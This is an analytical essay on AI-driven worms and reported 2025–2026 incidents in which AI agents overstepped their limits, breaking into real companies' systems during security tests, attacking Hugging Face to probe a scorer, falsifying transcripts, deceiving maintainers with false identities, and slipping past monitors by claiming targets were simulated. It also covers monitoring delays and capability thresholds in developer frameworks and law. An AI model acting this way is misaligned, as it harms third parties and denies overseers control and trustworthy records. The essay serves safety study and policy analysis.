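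Security software can also search for the weights themselves if every infected machine holds the same model file, but a differently compressed version would not match, and many people have such files for legitimate reasons. A worm could avoid sending the weights itself by having each new machine download them from a public website, as Zhou and Freeman suggest. The website's operator could then notice unusual downloads and block them, which restores some of the central control that a worm that runs its own model is supposed to escape.

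Most of the routes in are also familiar. The Toronto worm used weaknesses common in company networks, which owners can fix before any worm arrives. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recommends isolating parts of a network from one another and using "zero-trust" security, in which a machine must prove its identity for every connection, even inside the company. It also proposes adapting the worm to find and patch weaknesses. Unlike Welchia, such a tool would have the owner's permission if a company ran it on its own machines.

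Patching helps less against an AI worm than it did against WannaCry, because the model can look for another route into the same machine. Defenders may also have much less time than the two months they had before WannaCry. The Toronto researchers argue that a worm acting within days of a flaw's disclosure could outpace most organisations. That seems right for organisations that take weeks to install updates, but such speed matters less for those that install urgent ones within a day or two.

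Defenders also have no single action that will stop every copy of a worm that runs its own models, unless its author builds in something like the web address that slowed WannaCry.

On household devices, removal depends mainly on internet providers. The iXBT article reports that providers cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days when they isolated infected home networks. If the number of infections fell by a constant percentage each day, it halved about every 3.8 days. An AI worm facing the same response would have to double faster than that to grow. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of "days" is too vague to show whether a worm would spread faster than providers removed it, but one that took a week to double would shrink.

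The comparison with Mirai is inexact, because an AI worm could be harder to stop in some ways and easier in others. Mirai stayed only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it, whereas an AI worm could store itself more permanently. Zhou and Freeman also expect AI botnets to adapt to defensive measures. But an AI worm's traffic would probably be easier for a provider to recognise, and its slow start would give providers more time to organise, although it could still grow where providers did nothing.

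A worm that an internet provider has cleared from a device can get back in the same way if the original weakness remains. Britain has banned default passwords on new connected devices, which closes one common route, but the ban doesn't protect devices people already own. Some of the companies that made those devices have gone out of business, so nobody will patch their products.

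## What would set a model going: an attacker, a misread task or the model itself

A model that could break into servers and run on them would still need something to start it, and the third premise of the argument for a threat is that something would. An attacker could order the model to act, or the model could misread a harmless task or keep working past the limits its operators meant to set. It might also act for ends of its own. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence for all of these causes except the last.

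### Intent or effect

Some of these cases count as malware under the US government's definition but not under the ISO one, because only the ISO definition requires intent.

Requiring harmful intent excludes accidents such as a faulty update that crashes thousands of computers, which nobody calls malware. But it also excludes Welchia, whose author may have meant well, and it suits language models badly, because a model's maker and its user may want different things from it. Judging by effect includes Welchia, which entered computers without permission. It doesn't have to include the faulty update, because the owners of those computers agreed to install the software.

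### An attacker's order

In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for a major AI-led spying operation, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats*. Anthropic stopped the operation.

A definition of malware that considered only the maker's intent would exclude Claude Code even while spies were using it, because Anthropic designed it to write software. That would be strange, since it makes no difference to the victims whether the software that spied on them was built for spying. If the user's intent counts too, the campaign meets both standards.

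An attacker of this kind is enough to satisfy the third premise. The attacker has the motive, so the model only has to comply. Refusals and account closures would not stop a group that ran its own open-weight model.

However, an attacker who wants a capable hacking agent may not want a worm. Spies usually prefer to stay unnoticed in networks they have chosen, and a system that picked its own targets could expose them or attack their own side. Fewer people would therefore release an AI worm than would use an AI agent to hack, but some probably would, given that the attackers behind NotPetya released a worm that destroyed data and could not be called back.

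### Told that it was a simulation

The misread tasks came from Anthropic's own safety testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

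All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

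| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
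| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this run in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, since Claude arguably had good reason to think that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. The company has since withdrawn much of this defence, concluding that it had relied too heavily on the models' own written reasoning. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

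The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system.

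Opus 4.7 seems to have made a more ordinary mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as a target Irregular had included in the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented that incident but might not have prevented Mythos 5's.

The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the same situation, the model continued its attack in most of the new attempts. The company had suggested in July, before the reruns, that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately.

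Mythos 5's package is the hardest case for a definition that requires intent. It stole login details from a real company, though no person had wanted a real company attacked. If only a person's intent counts, a working program for stealing login details was not malware. If a model's purposes also count, someone has to establish what Mythos 5 believed and was trying to do, and Anthropic's experience shows how hard that is. Judging the package by its effect avoids both problems. PyPI, the public library of Python software where the package appeared, removed it in about an hour, and its automatic security systems could work without information about the author's intent.

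Harmful unauthorized action is therefore enough to make a system malware, and that includes Opus 4.7, which did its damage directly. The term applies only to the system that was attacking the company, not to other copies of Opus 4.7 that were answering customers' questions that day.

Intent still helps predict whether attacks will continue. A criminal who fails with one attack can return the next day with another. The Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models had no reason to keep attacking after the exercise ended.

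### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary check

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not misunderstand what was real. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI deactivated after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and roughly 700 of those took part in the attack.

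Because of an error in the test, many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could solve: the flaw they had to use did not allow an attack. They began to look for another way to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they did not submit them because they believed the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

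Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to find a way around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

The only human instruction was to solve some security exercises. The agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. This supports the third premise more strongly than the Claude incidents do, because correcting a false belief about the internet would not have stopped them from joining.

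The agents also cooperated in ways that are hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to produce information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found minor falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An agent that can alter the record of its actions would be harder for defenders to trace. Anthropic found neither coordination nor concealment in its four incidents.

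This was not a worm, however. The number of agents on the board grew because OpenAI launched more of them and the new ones found the board. Agents passed information and instructions to one another, as the assistants in the Morris II experiment did, but METR does not describe any of them copying its weights to another machine. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs stopped on 12 July.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from the report. They had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The counts may therefore be off. The conclusion about motive is probably more reliable, because the agents under study discussed the scorer at length with one another and in their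 private reasoning.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

Later the same month, AISI had a similar problem with a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. AISI ran one exercise 122 times with several models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that 10 of the runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

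The agents created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people maintaining software there. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public project. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI knows of no real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's explanation that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

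Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that companies use to block hacking requests. AISI accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that its design choices helped make the behaviour possible and that faults in the set-up led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that the exercise had no permitted solution. OpenAI points out, however, that the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not.

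Willison's objection is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a customer's coding assistant, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who would also give an agent internet access and remove whatever filters they could. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". "New" is doubtful, since Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, although nobody had noticed it by July.

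In all of these cases, somebody had told a model to attack something. In most, the model had failed to reach its target by the permitted route or had decided that there wasn't one. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's internal model could not reach their fictional targets, and many of the OpenAI agents had impossible tasks. The risk seems especially high when a model's attack is blocked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use for roughly this reason, and ordinary users seldom ask for a cyberattack.

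METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder.

### Measuring propensity

Propensity is how readily a model does something it is able to do. A single success proves that a model has an ability, but measuring a propensity requires many runs in which the model has an opportunity to act and is free to ignore it.

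OpenAI built such an opportunity after the Hugging Face attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a honeypot, a tempting target planted to see who attacks it. The researchers chose some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in a service outside the assigned target. Taking that flag required a substantial attack, so a model was unlikely to take it by accident. A model that respected its limits would leave the service alone however often it failed at the assigned problem.

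| Model | Share of runs with an out-of-scope attack | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | Hardest problems, maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | Hardest problems, maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 5.51% | No added safety instructions |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | No added safety instructions |

The figures for the two Cyber models come from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Cyber made no such attacks when it had the safety instructions it would receive in actual use. All the results are OpenAI's own.

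The Cyber models were probably tested on a different mix of problems or under different settings than Sol, so the table is not good evidence of a steady fall from 55% to almost nothing. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to refuse fewer high-risk requests, so a rate one tenth as high as Sol's would be surprising if both had been given the same test. Sol's own figure also varies. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes 48% from OpenAI's launch announcement. The comparisons between Sol and Astra, and between the two Cyber models, are safer.

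It also matters whether a model was trained for the test. OpenAI says it did not include honeypots in Astra's training to prepare it for this one, though it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. But GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Its 0.07% may partly reflect familiarity with that situation, so Astra's zero is better evidence of restraint that carries over to new situations.

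Astra did much worse in a different AISI test, which simulated difficult security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other language models invented the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims by tampering with software they rely on. OpenAI reports that Astra's actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and creating false identities to deceive developers.

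Astra looks far more restrained than Sol in OpenAI's test but less restrained than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's. This may be partly because AISI's result also reflects skill. If two models were equally willing to start an attack, the more capable one would complete it more often. But Astra was clearly willing to start one at least sometimes.

Astra's behaviour also depended heavily on its instructions. In one set of AISI tests, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Careful operators can therefore prevent most of these attacks with a clearer prompt, but a criminal has no reason to write one.

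Low rates can still produce incidents when a company runs enough agents. At 0.07%, a batch of 20,000 runs would be expected to contain

20,000 × 0.0007 = 14 out-of-scope attacks,

and there would be an even chance of at least one after about 990 runs. A result of zero has a similar limit. If a model makes no attacks in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.3% after 1,000 runs.

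These calculations treat each run as separate, but in July the runs affected one another. A single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. The average agent's propensity is therefore a poor predictor of what a large group will do if one member can recruit the rest. OpenAI has begun to test for this by giving models access to a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or posted on the board in 27% of runs but never followed them.

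### When a model suspects a test

All these rates are harder to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. At a slightly lower setting, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

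OpenAI gave Astra and Sol more than 54,000 past tasks from its own programmers and compared how often each did something a user would strongly object to. Astra did so 53% less often. The gap was similar, at 57%, when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. This suggests that stated suspicion of being tested does not explain the improvement. Astra may still have suspected tests without saying so, and OpenAI also found that it has more control than Sol over what appears in its written reasoning.

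A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back because it expects to be graded, or attack freely because it thinks nothing is real. AISI points out that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly concluded that it was. If Astra attacks only in those cases, AISI's results are weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real. Anthropic later recreated the incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this to a real company. It would be a fair estimate only if they were as bad as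 Mythos 5 at recognizing a real target.

The same confusion can affect the systems that monitor models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true. Filters that block hacking requests would have stopped the attack.

### Spreading for its own ends

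No model is known to have spread itself outside a test for its own ends in any of the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed in 2026. Anthropic reported in July that, in the three cases it then knew about, Claude had not copied itself out of the company's systems or deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic's later assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task. METR traced the Hugging Face attack to the agents' efforts to pass their tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also says Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were focused on their evaluations rather than on independent goals.

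This is fairly good evidence about models inside the large companies, which keep transcripts and have now searched a great many of them, but weaker evidence about models used elsewhere. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and nobody keeps a central record of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

A model could spread because copying itself helped with a task, even if it had no wish to survive or multiply. The OpenAI agents recruited one another because cooperation was useful, and an agent short of computing power might copy itself to a stranger's server for a similar reason. No such case is known, but it would require only the persistence that agents have already shown and the copying skills that Palisade tested.

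Varun Chandrasekaran, the University of Illinois computer engineer who found Anthropic's worm research unsurprising, considers people the larger danger for now. He told AFP, in a report that The Herald carried, that "a malicious human being is now supercharged with AI" and that this was already happening at scale. The known cases fit his view, since GTG-1002 chose its victims and meant to spy on them, whereas the models that went too far in 2026 were mostly in tests, without the filters that customers' versions have.

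The two dangers can also combine. A criminal who gave an agent a difficult target, an open internet connection and no limits would recreate the conditions of the July incidents. The agent might then attack people the criminal had never thought of, and the criminal might be no better than AISI at noticing in time.

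## Capability thresholds proposed by developers and lawmakers

Large AI developers try to decide how carefully to guard a model before it causes an incident by testing it against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. California law now requires such promises, and a European code of practice encourages them. A threshold that described an AI worm would give a developer warning before one of its models could run one. Most published thresholds describe the abilities of a very skilled hacker, and few mention self-replication.

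### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model is High if it makes a known route to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

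OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes whatever currently keeps attackers from working on a larger scale. The model could do this by running whole operations by itself against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating both the search for useful flaws and the attacks that exploit them. OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened", so whether a model qualifies in the first way depends heavily on which systems OpenAI's testers choose.

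The Critical threshold is much harder to reach. A model connected to tools would have to find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. A model would also reach the threshold if it could devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Both cyber levels measure what the model can do by itself. OpenAI's High level for biology instead measures uplift, meaning whether the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Autonomous action is the better measure for malware, because a worm runs without a human user once it has been released.

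If a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access. The company must also guard against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it internally on a large scale. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

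OpenAI's rating depends on judgement as well as test scores. The company runs automated tests with threshold scores set in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best harness available, and they treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. These rules are sensible for assessing the risk of worms, because much of the Toronto worm's capability came from its harness.

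### Self-copying as a research topic

OpenAI puts self-copying in a separate list of "Research Categories", under the name Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, whether or not somebody told it to. OpenAI has set no High or Critical level or safeguards for this ability. The only response it lists is to move the category to the tracked list.

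OpenAI used to rank replication higher. Its original framework, from December 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy, under which a model would have counted as Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human direction. When OpenAI split up that category in April 2025, it kept self-improvement on the tracked list but moved replication off it because it considered the threat models "not yet sufficiently mature".

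A risk can join the tracked list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 one could reasonably argue that replication was not yet measurable, because AISI had only just published RepliBench. Since then, Palisade Research and the Toronto team have each measured how often a model breaks into a machine and copies itself there. Severity is the criterion still in doubt, because nobody has shown that an AI worm would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

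Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, rejected OpenAI's reasoning at the time. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argued that defending only against moves one can "lay out in detail" is doomed to fail, especially against autonomous replication. The objection has some force, although a developer can't easily test for a danger that nobody has described. Researchers have now described replication stage by stage, so that difficulty no longer applies to it.

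The definition of Autonomous Replication and Adaptation also excludes harm that a model could do only by using abilities from the tracked categories, which include hacking. A model that rents servers for its copies therefore falls into the research category, while one that breaks into servers falls under cybersecurity, where neither level refers to copying. OpenAI covers hacking and self-replication separately but has no threshold for a model that hacks into servers to copy its own weights there.

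### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also began with replication thresholds and later dropped them. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company removed that level in its February 2025 revision and added levels for a model's ability to undermine human control by evading oversight.

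Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stronger protection. The second version, in October 2024, replaced that threshold with a checkpoint based on whether a model could do software work that takes a skilled person two to eight hours. It listed cyber operations as a subject to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. Replication was therefore no longer a formal threshold when Anthropic issued version 3 in February 2026.

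The reason for these changes was that a model that can do a day's programming unattended probably has most of the skills it needs to install a copy of itself, and programming is easier to test. But a general programming test doesn't directly measure whether a model can get its weights onto a stranger's machine, the step at which many of Palisade's runs failed.

The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1 (2026). Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This definition concerns help to an attacker, but carrying out the attack itself would presumably count as a great deal of help.

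In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a further set of levels in some fields, called Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, appended note). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Version 3.1 also merges the section on misalignment with the one on AI research, so a danger that involves neither a human attacker nor automated research has no section of its own.

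Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to the company's newest model, assessing it against both sets of levels and covering cybersecurity in a separate part. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. This verdict is becoming common, which makes the consequences of an uncertain rating as important as the threshold itself.

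Meta's framework of February 2025 described catastrophic attacks and considered how much closer a model would bring each one. In one scenario, an automated attack takes over a company network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. In another, a model finds and exploits zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The framework did not include replication among its scenarios. Meta promised to withhold a model that gave significant uplift towards one of the listed scenarios and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one.

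### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts with no meaningful human oversight. Those acts, the part of the definition most relevant to malware, are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

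California's definition comes closer to describing an AI worm than anything in the companies' cyber levels. It requires only that the harm was great enough and that no one was meaningfully in charge, not that the attack involved a hardened target, a zero-day or a new strategy. NotPetya cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. A similar attack driven by a language model alone could do ten times the damage California's limit requires, but that would be a small fraction of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI calls severe.

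The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own capability thresholds, rather than setting one itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, divides cyber ability into three tiers. The top tier repeats the definition of Critical word for word. The middle tier repeats most of the definition of High and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". It therefore combines a test of uplift with a test of autonomous action.

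OpenAI's document also separates two kinds of autonomous conduct that California's law groups together. It lists conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft under "loss of control", and leaves cyberattacks to the cyber tiers. An unattended cyberattack therefore has to meet OpenAI's definition of a skilled attack before it reaches a high tier, while the law treats it as a danger whether or not the target is hardened.

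The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It asks developers to assess four systemic risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by lowering barriers for attackers or automating the discovery of flaws. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code lists self-replication among its possible causes.

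OpenAI's loss-of-control entry closely follows the European one but omits self-replication. It lists self-improvement twice, so the omission may be a drafting error. The closest it comes to replication is a top-tier example of a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they cover self-improvement risks.

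No court has yet had to interpret a capability threshold from either the Californian or the European approach. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but on grounds of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Such a claim depends on what the company knew and did, regardless of how capable its models were.

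### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Uplift or autonomous action | Targets | Copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High cyber (2025) | Autonomous action | Reasonably hardened systems, or any with useful flaws | Absent |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber (2025) | Autonomous action | Hardened systems | Absent |
| OpenAI, replication research category (2025) | Autonomous action | None specified | Included, with no level set |
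| OpenAI, top tier for loss of control (2026) | Autonomous action | None specified, but defenders resist | At most implied |
| Google DeepMind, cyber (2025) | Uplift | None specified, but the attack has high impact | Absent |
| Anthropic, second policy (2024) | No formal cyber threshold | None | Replaced by a test of software work |
| Meta (2025) | Uplift towards automated attacks | Fully patched networks and well-secured software | Absent |
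| California, SB 53 | Autonomous action | Any, if the harm is great enough | Absent, though evading control counts |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Both | Any, including critical systems | A possible source of loss of control |

### A worm below the cyber thresholds

WannaCry is a useful test of these definitions, because any threshold meant to cover dangerous worms should also cover an AI system with the same capabilities. Such a system would use someone else's exploit to attack only unpatched machines, which are not reasonably hardened. It would fit neither of OpenAI's examples of High and would fall far short of Critical. OpenAI might still rate it High on the broader ground that it let attackers work on a larger scale, but testers guided by the examples would tend to focus on more difficult targets.

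The Toronto worm is a more realistic case. It spread even though its small model was almost certainly weaker than OpenAI's best model of 2025, which OpenAI did not treat as High in cybersecurity. The whole system arguably met the High definition because it found and exploited flaws automatically, but that depends on whether flaws planted in a test network count as "operationally relevant". There is a fair case that they do, since the weaknesses were common. However, a developer who tested the same model with an ordinary harness would probably have rated it much lower.

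Legal thresholds based on computing power would miss it too. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and under the AI Act a model is presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 27 billion weights, like the smallest Qwen model in Palisade's test, reaching California's line would take

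10^26 ÷ (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 6 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 600 trillion. Reaching the European line would take about 60 trillion. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models of 2025, so a model of this size would probably fall short of both lines unless its developer spent far more on later training. European regulators can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but somebody has to notice it first.

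A defender of the thresholds can reply that developers were right to write them for their strongest models, which are usually the first to acquire a dangerous skill. If a company's strongest model can't break into hardened systems, its smaller models almost certainly can't either, so the company doesn't need to test every product against the worst case. OpenAI applies this reasoning explicitly, and ordinarily requires no further safeguards when it compresses or adapts a model that fell short of its High capability threshold.

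OpenAI treats compressing a model as needing no new safeguards, which is sound if the danger depends only on the model's skill. For a worm, the danger also depends on the model's size. GLM-5.2, for example, was too large for Anthropic's television boxes. Compression may make a model slightly less skilled but much easier to copy to a seized machine, so it could turn a model that is useless to a worm into a practical one.

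The reply is stronger on what a developer can achieve. OpenAI does not control the open-weight models that other companies release, so strict rules for its own small models will not prevent a worm if a criminal can download an adequate model elsewhere. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

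That is a reason to set the missing threshold at the release of weights, where it would matter most. OpenAI already counts releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment. At that point, a developer could test the model on the whole sequence, from break-in to working copy, using ordinary targets and a harness built for the purpose. The developers that most need such a rule may be those with no framework, and only a law could bind them.

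### What happened when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was first tested in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

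OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, and later dated the start of the two-week pause to the attack. The threshold therefore cannot account for the whole pause. Its effect is clearer in the rules that applied specifically to Astra, such as the requirement for the strictest level of security in any work involving the model.

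Some of the new safeguards limited what a model could reach. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly and arranged its networks so that one compromised service could not open a path to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

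Those two stages could take an hour. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make one copy on a poorly defended target, so a model that had escaped might copy itself once or twice before anyone stopped it. The isolation is meant to prevent escape, and the monitoring is meant to limit what a model can do if it escapes anyway. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

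*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This shows a weakness of capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to a model's estimated ability. If the estimate is too low, the model will lack safeguards that its actual ability warrants.

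OpenAI later replayed the July attack with the expanded monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely.

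On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, after tests in which the model broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The company had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, and at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

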